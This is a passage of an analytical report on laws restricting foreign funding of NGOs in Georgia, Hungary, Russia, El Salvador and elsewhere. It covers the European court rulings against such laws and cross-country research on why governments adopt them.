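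Prime Minister Robert Fico's government answered by ordering ministries to audit NGOs under powers they already had. According to SITA's *Úrad vlády schválil kontrolu mimovládnych organizácií, opozícia kritizuje zásah do občianskej spoločnosti*, he argued that NGOs receive about €400 million a year in state subsidies and tax revenue. That is a reason to publish how NGOs spend public money, but the state already published its subsidy contracts, and the sum has no bearing on private donors.

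### Kyrgyzstan's copy of the Russian law

President Sadyr Japarov signed Kyrgyzstan's law in April 2024. It copies the trigger, labelling duty, reports, audits and six-month suspensions from Russia's 2012 law, though it uses the term "foreign representatives" for the groups it covers. An earlier draft included prison terms of up to ten years for running an NGO that officials considered harmful, but parliament removed them.

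Russia's law began in the same form and was later broadened, so the Kyrgyz law may eventually reach further than its current text does.

### Georgia's three designs

Georgia has tried a funding test, a control test and a permit system since 2024, and has kept all three.

The *Law of Georgia on Transparency of Foreign Influence* (Parliament of Georgia, 2024) covers non-profits that get more than 20% of their yearly income from a "foreign power". It also covers broadcasters, newspapers and news websites, but for them the 20% applies only to non-commercial income. The law calls them all "organisations pursuing the interests of a foreign power", although no clause requires them to pursue those interests.

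The definition of a foreign power includes everyone who is not a Georgian citizen and every organisation founded under foreign law. Money from a Georgian company also counts as foreign if the company has received foreign income, as with a donation from a Tbilisi winery that exports to Poland. Income from an unidentified source is treated the same way, including anonymous coins in a charity's collection box.

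Registration is free, and the law requires no label on publications. Its harshest provisions concern inspections. Officials may inspect an organisation every six months, on their own initiative or in response to a written complaint. They can demand personal data and any secret except a state secret, and anyone who holds this information must hand it over at once. They can also register an organisation that has failed to apply. The fine for evading registration is GEL 25,000 (about $9,000). Refusing to fill in the declaration adds a fine of GEL 10,000, then GEL 20,000 if the refusal continues, and an appeal does not suspend the penalty. The law contains no prison terms. Parliament evidently intends to keep the law, since it moved enforcement from the justice ministry to the State Audit Office in May 2026.

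The second design is the *Foreign Agents Registration Act* (Parliament of Georgia, 2025), in force since 31 May 2025, which Georgian officials presented as a translation of the American act of the same name (FARA). It copies FARA's control test and covers agents who take part in political activity, public relations, fundraising or lobbying for a foreign principal. The official English version merges several of the American clauses, so it is unclear whether foreign financing is a further condition or another way of coming under the law.

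An agent must file a sworn statement within ten days, listing all employees and describing their work, and update it every six months. Anything the agent distributes for the principal must carry a conspicuous notice that the agent is acting for that principal, and the agent must give the authorities two copies within 48 hours. Wilful breaches carry a fine of up to GEL 10,000 or up to five years in prison. Purely religious, charitable, academic, scientific or artistic work is exempt. A news outlet is exempt only if Georgian citizens own at least 80% of it and no foreign principal finances it, so outlets that rely on foreign grants do not qualify.

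The test covers people who act at a foreign principal's request as well as on its orders, so its reach depends on how "request" is interpreted. If a funder invites proposals on judicial reform and an NGO sends one, an official could say that the NGO wrote its report at the funder's request. A country that copies the American statute does not settle such questions, because it does not also adopt the court decisions and official guidance that limit the statute.

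The argument over agency matters less under Georgia's third design, which has required government consent for foreign grants since April 2025. Recipients without consent at first risked only fines, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Georgia moves to tighten restrictive media funding laws, add lengthy jail terms* (2026). Parliament made accepting such grants without consent a crime on 4 March 2026. The maximum penalty is now six years in prison for a person and liquidation for an organisation, according to ICNL's *Amendments to Georgia's Law on Grants and Related Legislation* (2026).

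The donor must normally apply for consent and submit the draft agreement. The March amendments also widened the meaning of "grant" in several ways:

- It can include payment for expertise or services. If a Berlin institute pays a Tbilisi lawyer to analyse Georgian election law, the fee may be a grant even though both sides signed an ordinary contract.
- It covers money that a recipient could use to influence the authorities or any part of society, even if the donor gave it for general running costs.
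- Recipients can include companies, foreign residents of Georgia, and organisations abroad whose work mainly concerns Georgia.
- People who already held a grant had one month to ask permission to spend what was left.

Under a permit system, unlike a disclosure law, an NGO that publishes every donor and every payment still commits a crime if it spends the money without consent. In April 2026 parliament exempted funds that embassies and international organisations use for certain activities, and some other categories of grant (ICNL, *Update on Amendments to Georgia's Law on Grants*, 2026), but it left the rule in place for most private donors. The Venice Commission reviewed the March amendments in October 2026. It urged Georgia to reconsider the criminal penalties and found terms such as "grant" too unclear for people to foresee how the law would apply, according to the news site Apsny.ge.

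When the government introduced the permit rule, it set up a state agency to offer NGOs grants from the budget instead. The Messenger's *Georgia to Close State Grant Management Agency by Year-End, Kobakhidze Says* (2026) reports that this agency will close by the end of 2026. Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze justified the closure by saying that an NGO is "an artificial phenomenon" invented for foreign political intervention. His objection therefore applies to all NGOs, including those with no foreign money. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026) describes these laws and related criminal investigations as together "decimating independent civil society".

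### Taxes and caps: El Salvador and Ethiopia

El Salvador's Legislative Assembly passed its Foreign Agents Law on 20 May 2025. Its stated aims are transparency about foreign influence on public opinion and the protection of security, sovereignty and stability, according to Amnesty International's *El Salvador* (2025). People and organisations must register if they act in the interest of a foreign principal, under its control, or with its funding (ICNL, 2025). The principal may be a private body, and the registry can add further kinds of principal.

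The distinctive feature of El Salvador's law is a 30% tax on foreign funds. A $100,000 grant pays for only $70,000 of work, so a foundation that wants to finance the full $100,000 must send about $143,000. The tax provides no information about the donor, so transparency cannot justify it. Amnesty International USA's *El Salvador Deepens Siege on Civil Society* (2025) reports that the executive can also impose fines of up to $250,000 and cancel an organisation's legal status.

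El Salvador Now's *Law Gives Government Discretion Over Which NGOs Face 30% Tax* (2025) reports that officials may decide which NGOs must pay the tax, and that the president may issue regulations defining the law's terms. Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador* (2025) describes broad powers to monitor, sanction and dissolve the organisations the law covers. Discretion over exemptions lets the government reward NGOs that avoid criticising it, which it could not do if every recipient had to pay the same rate.

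The law took effect on 7 June 2025 and gave organisations 90 days to register. The finance ministry soon began collecting the tax. Its notice *Presentación del informe mensual de retención sobre agentes extranjeros F935* (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2025) introduced a monthly form for reporting the amounts withheld, starting with September. The organisations now liable include Acción Ciudadana, a watchdog that had reported on the governing party's refusal to name its funders. It announced its registration on 1 September, according to El Salvador Now's *Acción Ciudadana Joins Foreign Agent Registry, Will Be Taxed on Donations* (2025).

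Ethiopia's Charities and Societies Proclamation of 2009 capped foreign funding at 10% of income for organisations working in certain fields, including human and democratic rights, the equality of ethnic groups and of the sexes, the rights of children and disabled people, conflict resolution, and the justice system. Organisations that took more from abroad were limited to other work, such as digging wells or running clinics.

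A Georgian NGO that gets more than 20% of its funding from abroad must register and report, while an Ethiopian rights group that got more than 10% had to return money or stop working on rights. Because few domestic donors in Ethiopia could replace foreign ones, the cap worked much like a ban on independent rights advocacy, without having to forbid any opinions. Ethiopia repealed the proclamation in 2019, and the law that replaced it let NGOs raise money from any lawful source.

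### Registers of work for foreign states

In Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada, the foreign principal must be a government or a body closely tied to one, such as a ruling party. These laws are narrower than FARA, under which a private person or foundation abroad can be a foreign principal. A grant from an independent foreign foundation falls outside the three countries' registers even if the foundation directs the work.

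Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme has been in force since December 2018. It covers people who lobby, communicate with the public or distribute money to influence Australian politics on behalf of a foreign principal. It applies only if the person acts under an arrangement with the principal or on its order, request or direction, and both sides understood that the person might do such work. Registrants disclose the relationship on a public website and on their political communications. A 2024 parliamentary review criticised how little the scheme had achieved, which supports the complaint that a control test mainly catches people who have nothing to hide.

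The United Kingdom opened its Foreign Influence Registration Scheme on 1 July 2025 under the National Security Act 2023. The original bill covered arrangements with any foreign organisation, including companies and charities, but ministers limited the main tier to foreign powers after businesses and NGOs objected. Anyone whom a foreign power directs to influence British politics must register within 28 days or face up to two years in prison. Funding from a foreign power does not count as direction on its own. A stricter tier, which applied to Russia and Iran when the scheme opened, covers almost any activity that those states direct and carries up to five years in prison.

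Canada's Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act became law in June 2024, but the register had not opened by the end of 2025. The register will cover arrangements to lobby officials, spread political messages or distribute money "under the direction of or in association with" a foreign principal. The words "in association with" allow a looser link to the foreign principal than British law requires. A university institute that organises a policy conference with a foreign ministry might have to register, even though it takes no orders from the ministry.

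The European Commission proposed a directive in December 2023 that would require every EU country to keep a register of lobbying for governments outside the EU. An organisation would have to register if a foreign government, or a body acting for one, paid it to influence EU or national policy. Core funding with no link to such work would not trigger registration. The draft limits penalties to administrative fines and requires EU governments to present registrants in neutral terms. Parliament and the member states had not agreed on a final text by the end of 2025.

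More than 200 NGOs opposed the plan before the Commission published it. They wanted one register for all lobbyists, since a separate list for foreign clients marks some lobbyists as suspect and leaves out others with as much influence. They also feared that governments hostile to NGOs would use an EU register to defend their own laws. The Commission's safeguards partly address these concerns by excluding most ordinary grants. But an NGO that a foreign aid agency pays to campaign for a particular policy would still have to register, even if it chose the cause itself.

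### The designs side by side

| Law | Trigger | Label | Duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary 2017 (since replaced) | HUF 7.2 million a year from abroad | "Organisation in receipt of support from abroad", on website and publications | Register with a court, report yearly, name larger donors | Dissolution by a court |
| Slovakia 2025 (expired August 2026) | Income above €35,000, foreign or domestic | None | Publish funding, name larger donors | Dissolution |
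| Kyrgyzstan 2024 | Foreign money and political activity | "Foreign representative" | Register, label materials, report, undergo audits | Suspension for up to six months without a court |
| Georgia 2024 | Over 20% of income from abroad | "Organisation pursuing the interests of a foreign power", in the register | Register, publish finances yearly, accept inspections | Fine of GEL 25,000, with further fines for continued refusal |
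| Georgia 2025, FARA copy | Acting for a foreign principal at its order, request, direction or control | "Agent of a foreign principal", on materials | File sworn statements and copies of materials | Five years in prison |
| Georgia 2025, grants rule widened in 2026 | Foreign grant, broadly defined | None | Obtain government consent | Six years in prison; liquidation |
| El Salvador 2025 | Foreign interest, control or funding | "Foreign agent" | Register, pay 30% tax | Fine of $250,000; loss of legal status |
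| Ethiopia 2009 (repealed 2019) | Over 10% of income from abroad | None on publications | Stay out of rights work and advocacy | Loss of licence and dissolution |
| Australia 2018 | Political work on behalf of a foreign state or political organisation | No status label; disclosure on communications | Register and report | Five years in prison |
| United Kingdom, in force 2025 | Political work directed by a foreign power; wider for listed states | None | Register within 28 days, sooner for listed states | Two years in prison; five for listed states |
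| Canada 2024 (register not open at end of 2025) | Political work directed by, or in association with, a foreign state | None | Register within 14 days | Five years in prison and a fine of C$5 million |
| EU proposal 2023 (not adopted at end of 2025) | Paid lobbying for a non-EU government | None | Register and keep records | Fine of 1% of annual turnover or budget |

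## Court judgments: what European courts found wrong with these laws

Two rulings contain most of what European judges have decided about foreign-funding laws. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, which enforces EU law against member states, decided *European Commission v Hungary* in 2020. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decided *Case of Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* in 2022. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the members of the Council of Europe. Both courts accepted that the public may have an interest in knowing who pays for advocacy, but they ruled against the government in each case.

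### Hungary: how a disclosure duty restricts the movement of money

The European Commission sued Hungary in February 2018 over its 2017 Act, which made NGOs with enough foreign income register, label themselves and name their larger donors. Sweden joined the case on the Commission's side. The Commission argued mainly that the Act breached Article 63 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids restrictions on moving capital between member states or between member states and the rest of the world. The court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, ruled on 18 June 2020.

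Hungary first objected that the Commission had no evidence of the Act's effects in practice. The judges replied that it didn't need any, because nobody disputed that the Act existed and applied, and the Commission could prove an infringement by analysing the text. The court's later findings on deterrence are therefore conclusions about the Act's likely effects, not measurements of its actual ones.

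The judges then had to decide whether a donation counts as capital. Earlier case law treated gifts and inheritances that cross a border as movements of capital, and the Act covered foreign money in any legal form, including loans and endowments.

Under EU law, a disclosure duty can restrict the movement of capital even if it only discourages people from sending money. The court found that the Act did this in several ways. Recipients had to register and present themselves publicly as an "organisation in receipt of support from abroad", which stigmatised them and could create "a climate of distrust" that put donors off. Only groups with foreign money had to do the extra paperwork. Publishing information about donors and their gifts could also discourage donations. Groups that failed to comply with these duties risked being dissolved.

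The court also found that the Act indirectly discriminated on the basis of nationality. If a donor in Győr and a donor in Vienna each gave a Budapest charity HUF 20 million, only the gift from Vienna would bring the charity under the Act and put the donor's name on record. Hungary pointed out that the Act referred to the source of the money and not to anyone's nationality, so it also covered gifts from a Hungarian living in Vienna. But EU law generally treats rules about residence as indirect discrimination because most people who live abroad are foreigners.

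Hungary's better argument was that domestic and foreign donors are not in the same position, because its authorities can check domestic donors more easily. The court answered only that a donor's place of residence cannot "by definition" establish an objective difference. This answer is weak because it does not address the difficulty of checking foreign donors. Later in the judgment, the court itself accepted that money from outside the EU may need closer control because authorities there do not cooperate under common EU rules.

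### Why transparency did not save the Act

A state may restrict the movement of capital if it has a good enough reason and the restriction is proportionate. It must prove the reason with facts about the case at hand. Hungary relied mainly on transparency and, failing that, on public security.

The court accepted transparency as a legitimate aim. It had earlier held that publishing who receives EU funds helps citizens take part in public debate, and it applied similar reasoning to private donations because some NGOs have significant influence on public life. This was a concession to Hungary, since the Venice Commission and Slovakia's Constitutional Court have taken a narrower view of transparency.

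The Act failed because Hungary could not show that this aim justified the duties it had imposed. The duties applied to foreign money from any country and to almost any organisation that received enough of it. Hungary did not explain why they were so broad or why it had not limited them to groups with a real influence on public debate. The judges concluded from the preamble's warning about foreign donors that Hungary wanted transparency because it regarded foreign money as dangerous. A law may not rest on a presumption, "made on principle and applied indiscriminately", that all foreign support and everyone who receives it threaten the state.

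Hungary's security argument failed for lack of evidence. Under EU law, a security justification requires "a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Hungary submitted figures showing that foreign funding of its NGOs had risen from HUF 68.4 billion (about €228 million) in 2010 to HUF 169.6 billion (about €565 million) in 2015. It did not show that the increase had led to any threat. The judges added that the Act's financial thresholds were clearly too low to correspond to a serious threat.

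### How fundamental rights came into the case

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states only when they implement EU law, which a national law on NGOs would not ordinarily do. But Hungary had relied on exceptions in EU law to defend its restriction on capital. The court held that a state relying on such exceptions is implementing EU law, so the Act also had to comply with the Charter.

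Article 12 of the Charter protects freedom of association, which includes an association's ability to operate and raise money without unjustified interference. Hungary argued that the label was a neutral statement of fact. The court read the label together with the preamble and found that it stigmatised the groups and spread mistrust of them. This leaves some doubt about whether the same label would be unlawful in a law with a less hostile preamble.

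Article 7 protects private life and Article 8 protects personal data. Hungary argued that people who fund NGOs seek to influence public life and should therefore have less privacy, as politicians do. The court disagreed because donors do not exercise a political role by giving money. But its reasoning on private life mainly protects individuals. A foundation cannot claim this protection for its name and finances unless its official name includes a person's name. Disclosure of institutional funders is therefore easier to defend than disclosure of individual donors.

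The Charter allows limits on these rights if they genuinely serve a general interest. The court had already rejected every interest that Hungary put forward, so the Act breached all three articles.

### What the Court of Justice left open

Under the judgment, governments can still require NGOs to disclose foreign funding. The court indicated that a law could target organisations which, given their aims and means, are "genuinely likely to have a significant influence on public life". It also said transparency may justify heavier restrictions on money from outside the EU than from another member state. A French foundation's grant to a Hungarian NGO therefore has more protection than an American foundation's grant, although the treaty covers both.

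It remains unclear what threshold would be high enough or whether a narrower law could require a label. The judges never had to decide either question because the Act failed on its underlying presumption about foreign money. A law requiring large campaign groups to name their main institutional funders, foreign and domestic, would probably have a good chance of surviving a court challenge, because it would avoid that presumption and mostly avoid the privacy problem.

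### Ecodefence v Russia: who could complain

On 14 June 2022, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for 73 Russian NGOs and some of their directors, who had challenged the 2012 foreign-agent law in 61 applications. The NGOs included the polling organisation Levada Centre, the human rights group Memorial, the election monitoring group Golos and small environmental groups. The court examined the case under Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on freedom of association, read in the light of Article 10, on freedom of expression. A state may restrict association only if the restriction has a clear basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society".

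Russia argued that some of the applicants were not victims, because the ministry had never put them on the register or because they had closed voluntarily. One of them, the Moscow Helsinki Group, had never been registered but said it had cut its staff and cancelled its annual training courses. Another, the LGBT organisation Coming Out, had dissolved itself because it expected the ministry to list it. The court held that people are already victims if a law forces them to change their conduct or risk punishment, so a group can challenge a law for its chilling effect without waiting for a fine.

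### Political activity and foreign funding

A restriction has a proper legal basis only if people can reasonably foresee how the authorities will apply it. The court found that neither of the Russian law's two conditions, political activity and foreign funding, met this standard.

Officials had treated cleaning riverbanks, handing out free condoms and syringes, and a discussion about full-day groups in nursery schools as political activity. The law exempted work to protect plants and animals, but the authorities counted Baikal Wave's work in this area as political once the group expressed an opinion on related official decisions. They also attributed people's private conduct to their organisations. Against Ryazan Memorial, for example, they relied on photographs that its director had posted on his own social media page.

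The authorities' reading of "foreign funding" was just as hard to predict. When a hotel in Oslo refunded the Civil Education Centre for overpaying for conference rooms, the authorities treated the refund as foreign money. Golos had turned down prize money from Norway, but a Russian court ruled on appeal that it had received the money, because only an owner could decide to refuse it. A later review overturned that ruling after Russia's ombudsman intervened. By July 2015, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner had counted at least 189 cases in Russian courts, with at least 121 decisions against the NGOs and at least 28 in their favour.

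The judges thought the definition of "foreign agent" itself was unusual but clear enough to pass this part of the test, because any NGO could see that foreign money in any amount might bring it under the law.

The court found Russia's restrictions too vague, which was enough for a violation. It also found them unnecessary, and that finding applies to precisely worded laws as well. If the court had ruled only on vagueness, Russia could have responded by writing the same restrictions in more precise language.

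### Why the Russian restrictions were not necessary

The applicants conceded that public oversight of foreign funding was a valid aim, and the court accepted in principle that transparency could help protect public order. It then asked whether Russia had given "relevant and sufficient" reasons for each of the law's main burdens.

The status of foreign agent rested on a presumption that donors control the groups they fund. Groups could not rebut this presumption, because the law treated evidence of their independence as irrelevant. The authorities had not claimed that any of the applicant groups acted on a foreign source's orders. Russia maintained that the label was neutral. The applicants cited a December 2016 survey in which 60% of respondents had negative associations with the term, 30% neutral and 3% positive. They also noted that Russia had objected when the court called Russia's representative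 the "Agent of the Russian Government", the usual title for a state's representative there. Russia offered no evidence that the label was neutral and did not explain why it had chosen the term.

The court found that foreign-agent status had damaged the groups' work. Regional officials told schools and universities to restrict participation in Yekaterinburg Memorial's events. After Sakhalin Environment Watch went on the register, the border guards who had worked with it against poaching wrote to end the cooperation.

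The judges assessed the reporting duties by looking at what the public could already find out. Since 2006, every Russian NGO had filed and published online a yearly report that listed its foreign funding in a separate section. The 2012 law required the same kinds of information more often, and Russia did not identify any gap in the older rules. This is the strongest point against the official justification of transparency, because a law that requires no new kinds of information can do little to make NGOs more transparent.

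The new duties were also expensive. The applicants put the cost of the compulsory annual audit at 50,000 to 250,000 roubles, whatever the size of the group. Woman's World, a group in Kaliningrad, said it had no money for an audit. The courts fined it 100,000 roubles, partly for not submitting one.

Russia said that groups could replace foreign grants with state grants. The court called this "a false alternative", because watchdogs should be free to raise money from a variety of sources. It noted that groups close to the state received by far the most grant money. According to the research it relied on, the main recipients included a hockey league and a bikers' club associated with President Putin.

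Finally, the fines were out of proportion to what the court regarded as regulatory offences. An ordinary NGO that failed to provide required information risked a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles, while a foreign agent risked 100,000 to 300,000. The lowest fine for failing to register or to use the label equalled 13 to 30 months of the minimum wage, depending on the year. The Committee against Torture dissolved itself because it could not pay 600,000 roubles in fines for unlabelled banners and internet posts.

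The court said that governments may still regulate foreign involvement more strictly in areas such as elections and the funding of political movements, and that transparency about NGOs with "substantial" foreign funding is a legitimate aim. It criticised Russia for setting no minimum amount of foreign funding or share of income from it. A law with a higher threshold, or one limited to electoral work, would therefore be easier to defend. But the court rejected the idea that human rights are a state's internal affair, in which any foreign interest is suspect.

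Russia committed a separate violation during the proceedings. In December 2021 the court ordered it to suspend the dissolution of two Memorial organisations until the case was over. Russia's Supreme Court refused to do so for one of them, International Memorial, and the authorities struck it off the state register on 5 April 2022.

### Kobaliya v Russia: media outlets and individuals

In *Case of Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights combined 107 applications and examined the later version of the law, which also covered media outlets and individuals.

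In October 2024 the court ruled for the applicants, finding that Russia had violated their rights to freedom of expression, freedom of association and private life. It said the label was stigmatising and misleading, and that the authorities applied the law too broadly and unpredictably. In 2022 the court had accepted Russia's stated aim in principle but faulted the means. This time it concluded that the legislation served to punish and intimidate people rather than to meet any need for transparency.

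The extension to individuals makes that conclusion easier to understand. Barring a journalist from teaching children or holding public office gives readers no information. Russia could at least argue that designating the journalist gave them new information, because NGOs had been filing public reports on foreign income since 2006 and journalists had not.

### Where the two courts differ

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg worked from the text of Hungary's law, while the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg had years of Russian decisions to examine. Reviewing the text is faster in principle, since the Commission can sue as soon as a law exists, but a record of decisions gives better evidence of harm. The Court of Justice was predicting when it wrote that Hungary's label could create mistrust, whereas the judges in *Ecodefence* could cite letters from schools and border guards.

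Discrimination between foreign and domestic money was central to the Hungarian case. The ruling on freedom of association in *Ecodefence* was based on whether the restrictions were clear and necessary, not on such discrimination. Much of the Luxembourg court's reasoning on capital would therefore not apply to a law that imposes equal duties on all NGOs, as Slovakia's did. The Strasbourg court could still rule against such a law if its terms were vague or its penalties excessive.

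The control test in Georgia's copy of FARA avoids the presumption that both courts objected to most. But it does not fix the law's vague definitions or heavy sanctions, and only the Strasbourg court gave detailed guidance on those.

The courts have also relied on each other. The Court of Justice used Strasbourg case law to interpret freedom of association. Two years later, the Strasbourg court adopted the Court of Justice's rule against a blanket presumption about foreign funding and cited its finding that even Hungary's milder label could stigmatise. That rule now applies to EU governments under both EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

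### No effect in Russia

The rulings changed nothing in Russia, which the Council of Europe had expelled in March 2022, three months before *Ecodefence*. According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, Russia then said it would pay compensation only for judgments given before 15 March 2022, and only in roubles to accounts in Russian banks. Both foreign-agent judgments came after that date. The group adds that even before its expulsion, Russia had essentially never done more than pay compensation.

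Putin signed Law 255-FZ one month after the *Ecodefence* judgment. The court had objected that foreign money does not prove foreign control. Under the new law, the government no longer needed to show foreign funding to designate someone a foreign agent.

NGOs in other Council of Europe countries, such as Georgia and Azerbaijan, can still rely on the same reasoning before the European Court of Human Rights. But such cases take a long time. The first of the Russian applications was filed in 2013, and many of the applicant organisations no longer existed when the court ruled.

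### Hungary's reply and the repeal

Hungary's justice minister, Judit Varga, responded to the 2020 judgment by stressing that the court had accepted transparency as a legitimate aim. In the Hungarian government's *We are committed to transparency of non-governmental organisations*, she said that the Act had not made it harder for NGOs to raise money or operate, and that the court had cited no specific data or evidence to the contrary. She also noted that the EU keeps a register of organisations that seek to influence its own decisions.

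Varga was right that the judgment contains no data on lost donations. But Hungary had to justify the restriction, and it had produced no evidence of a threat. Her comparison with the EU register is weaker, because registration there depends on what an organisation does, not on which country its money comes from.

Parliament repealed the Act in April 2021, ten months after the judgment. The Act had been in force since June 2017, according to ClientEarth's *A major win for the civil society of Hungary*. The Commission can ask the court to fine a state that ignores a judgment, which probably helped to persuade the government. The replacement law dropped the foreign-funding trigger and had the State Audit Office report on larger NGOs capable of influencing public life. That wording closely follows what the court had left open as a lawful option.

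### The Sovereignty Protection Office

In December 2023 Hungary passed another law, which set up a Sovereignty Protection Office to look for people and organisations that served foreign interests and might influence voters. The new law had no funding threshold and no register of recipients. The office opened on 1 February 2024. It could demand any information, pass it to other authorities and publish its findings, and no court could review its investigations. Euronews (2024) reports that the secret services had to assist it.

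The office mostly published studies that echoed Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's positions on Ukraine, migration and the EU. The studies often accused opposition politicians, journalists, NGOs and academics of serving "foreign interests", according to The Straits Times' *Hungary’s government moves to abolish Orban-era Sovereignty Protection Office*. The 2017 Act labelled only groups whose funding reached a threshold, but the office could damage a group's reputation with a report regardless of the group's funding.

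The Commission took Hungary to the Court of Justice again in October 2024, in case C-829/24. It did not ask for interim measures, which could have suspended the law during the case. An EUobserver article argued that this gave Orbán two years to use the law before the 2026 election, as he had intended from the start.

Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the court on the case, gave her opinion on 12 February 2026, which the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises in *Advocate General Kokott* (2026). She accepted that a state may act against covert lobbying, disinformation and other attempts to influence its politics for a foreign power, and the Commission did not object to rules against foreign funding of parties and candidates. But Kokott found that some of the office's powers were disproportionate and indirectly discriminated against foreign service providers. She wrote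 that the threat of an investigation and an accusatory report could lead journalists to censor themselves and could make it harder for associations to work and raise money. She also found that the law did not reliably protect personal data or confidential communication between lawyers and clients.

Her opinion extends the 2020 reasoning to a law without a compulsory label, because official reports can also stigmatise. The opinion does not bind the court, but Telex's *Law establishing Sovereignty Protection Office violates EU law* (2026) notes that such opinions usually indicate the outcome.

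### The 2025 bill and the change of government

While that case was pending, Orbán's party, Fidesz, proposed a much harsher law. The 2025 bill would have let the office list foreign-funded organisations, whose work the authorities could then restrict or shut down. Rzeczpospolita's *Koniec „putinizacji” Węgier?* reports that organisations could have been fined 25 times the money they had received and, in extreme cases, dissolved. Government spokesman Zoltán Kovács justified the bill by saying that millions of dollars from American and Brussels sources went to NGOs and newsrooms with ideological agendas. The bill led to mass protests, and Fidesz eventually withdrew it.

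The 2020 judgment removed one law but did not change the government's policy. Within five years Hungary had an investigating office with wider powers than any in the 2017 Act, and a bill with far heavier penalties. Litigation was also too slow to prevent the harm, since Kokott's opinion came two years after the office opened and two months before the election. The policy ended because Fidesz, after 16 years in power, lost the April 2026 election to the centre-right Tisza party.

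Abolishing the office had been one of Tisza's main campaign promises. Orbán's majority had written the office into the constitution, so parliament removed that provision on 15 June. On 30 June it voted 135 to 44, with six abstentions, to abolish the office, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026). The law was to take effect 15 days after promulgation. It transfers the office's assets to the justice ministry but does not reassign its functions.

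The law abolishing the office describes it as a means of putting political pressure on citizens, organisations and the media. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, told parliament that the office, which had accused its targets of serving foreign interests, had itself served Russia's interests instead of Hungary's.

Abolition does not automatically end case C-829/24. The Court of Justice judges an infringement as it stood when the Commission's deadline for compliance expired, so it can still rule on the 2023 law unless the Commission withdraws the case. A ruling would show how far a member state may go in investigating foreign influence on its politics, a question the 2020 judgment did not address.

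## Cross-country statistics: who adopts these laws and what happens to aid

Political scientists have compared many countries to find out which governments restrict foreign funding of NGOs and whether donors then send less money. They usually record whether each country's law contained a given restriction in each year, then look for conditions that tend to come before it.

### How many countries restrict foreign funding

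Christensen and Weinstein (2013), in *Defunding Dissent*, collected data on nearly 100 countries and found that 20 had tightened their rules on foreign funding since 2002. Their *Supplementary Figures for "Defunding Dissent"* show that in 2011, 12 of 98 countries prohibited foreign funding of NGOs, 39 restricted it and 47 left it unrestricted. Changes to limits on political advocacy by NGOs were less common, with only five countries making them since 2002.

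Other researchers arrived at different totals. In *Hands Off My Regime!*, Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2016) found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries had adopted a restrictive funding law in two decades. Bromley, Schofer and Longhofer (2020), in *Contentions over World Culture*, counted over 60 countries across all income levels. Chaudhry (2022), in *The Assault on Civil Society*, counted countries by type of rule and found that between 1990 and 2013, 38 required government approval for foreign funding, 24 had prohibitions on it, and 12 made NGOs receive it through government banks.

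The totals differ partly because the researchers chose different countries and partly because they disagree about what counts as a restriction. In *Illiberal Norm Diffusion*, Glasius, Schalk and De Lange (2020) leave out laws that only require NGOs to disclose their funders, reasoning that such laws regulate NGOs without necessarily restricting them. Chaudhry counts the same requirement as a barrier to funding. None of the researchers counts foreign-agent laws separately, so a law that labels NGOs as foreign agents can end up in the same category as one that requires a permit.

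Rutzen (2015), the president of ICNL, which tracks NGO laws, reported that funding rules made up 35% of recent restrictive measures and that about half were general rules on how NGOs register and operate. Sixty countries that receive aid from rich donors passed at least one significant restriction of any kind on NGOs between 2005 and 2019. These datasets all stop too early to include the laws that Kyrgyzstan, Georgia, El Salvador and Uganda have passed since 2024.

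| Study | Countries | Years | Outcome | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and Weinstein | 98 | Rules as of 2011 | Foreign funding free, restricted or prohibited | Simple comparisons and case studies |
| Dupuy and colleagues | 153 low- and middle-income | 1993–2012 | Adoption of a restrictive funding law | Event history |
| *Contentions over World Culture* | Over 60 adopters | 1994–2015 | Adoption of a restrictive funding law | Event history |
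| Glasius and colleagues | 96 | 1992–2016 | Number and type of restrictions | Count regression and event history |
| Chaudhry | All with at least 500,000 people | 1990–2013 | Legal restrictions; violence against activists | Logistic and count regression |

An event-history analysis follows each country year by year until it passes a law, and estimates which conditions made passage more likely. Researchers have used this method to test four explanations for why governments pass these laws: they fear losing elections, they are reacting to foreign aid, they are copying their neighbours, or they are rejecting liberal ideas that NGOs carry across borders.

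### Fear of losing elections

NGOs train election observers, encourage people to vote and publicise fraud, all of which can help an opposition. If governments restrict foreign funding for this reason, the restrictions should be most common where elections are contested and the government is willing to tilt them in its own favour.

Christensen and Weinstein found this pattern in a simple comparison. Most countries that let the opposition run between 2001 and 2010, and whose elections raised no concerns about fairness, left foreign funding unrestricted. Most countries that kept the opposition out, and whose elections did raise such concerns, restricted or prohibited foreign funding. The comparison does not adjust for other factors, and a government that manipulates elections probably also has other reasons to dislike NGOs.

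Chaudhry adjusted for the level of democracy, national income, population, civil war and general repression. She rated the competitiveness of legislative elections on a seven-point scale. Her estimates imply that each step up the scale raises the odds of barriers to foreign funding by about 31%. Each point on a separate 21-point scale of democracy lowers those odds by about 18%. These results suggest that governments are most likely to restrict foreign funding when they face real opponents at the polls but few other democratic constraints.

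The absolute risk stays low, with a predicted probability below about 10% even where elections are most competitive. The scale for competitiveness is also crude. A country gets the top score if several parties compete and the largest gets less than 75% of the vote, which would include many elections that are not close.

Voule reported that governments often restrict NGOs before an election, but Dupuy and colleagues argue that they tend to do so after winning a competitive one, because they then have years before they face voters again and can withstand some criticism. Dupuy and colleagues' OpenGlobalRights article, *What drives the crackdown on NGOs, and how can it be stopped?*, therefore advises NGOs to seek legal protection before an election, when politicians may be more willing to make commitments.

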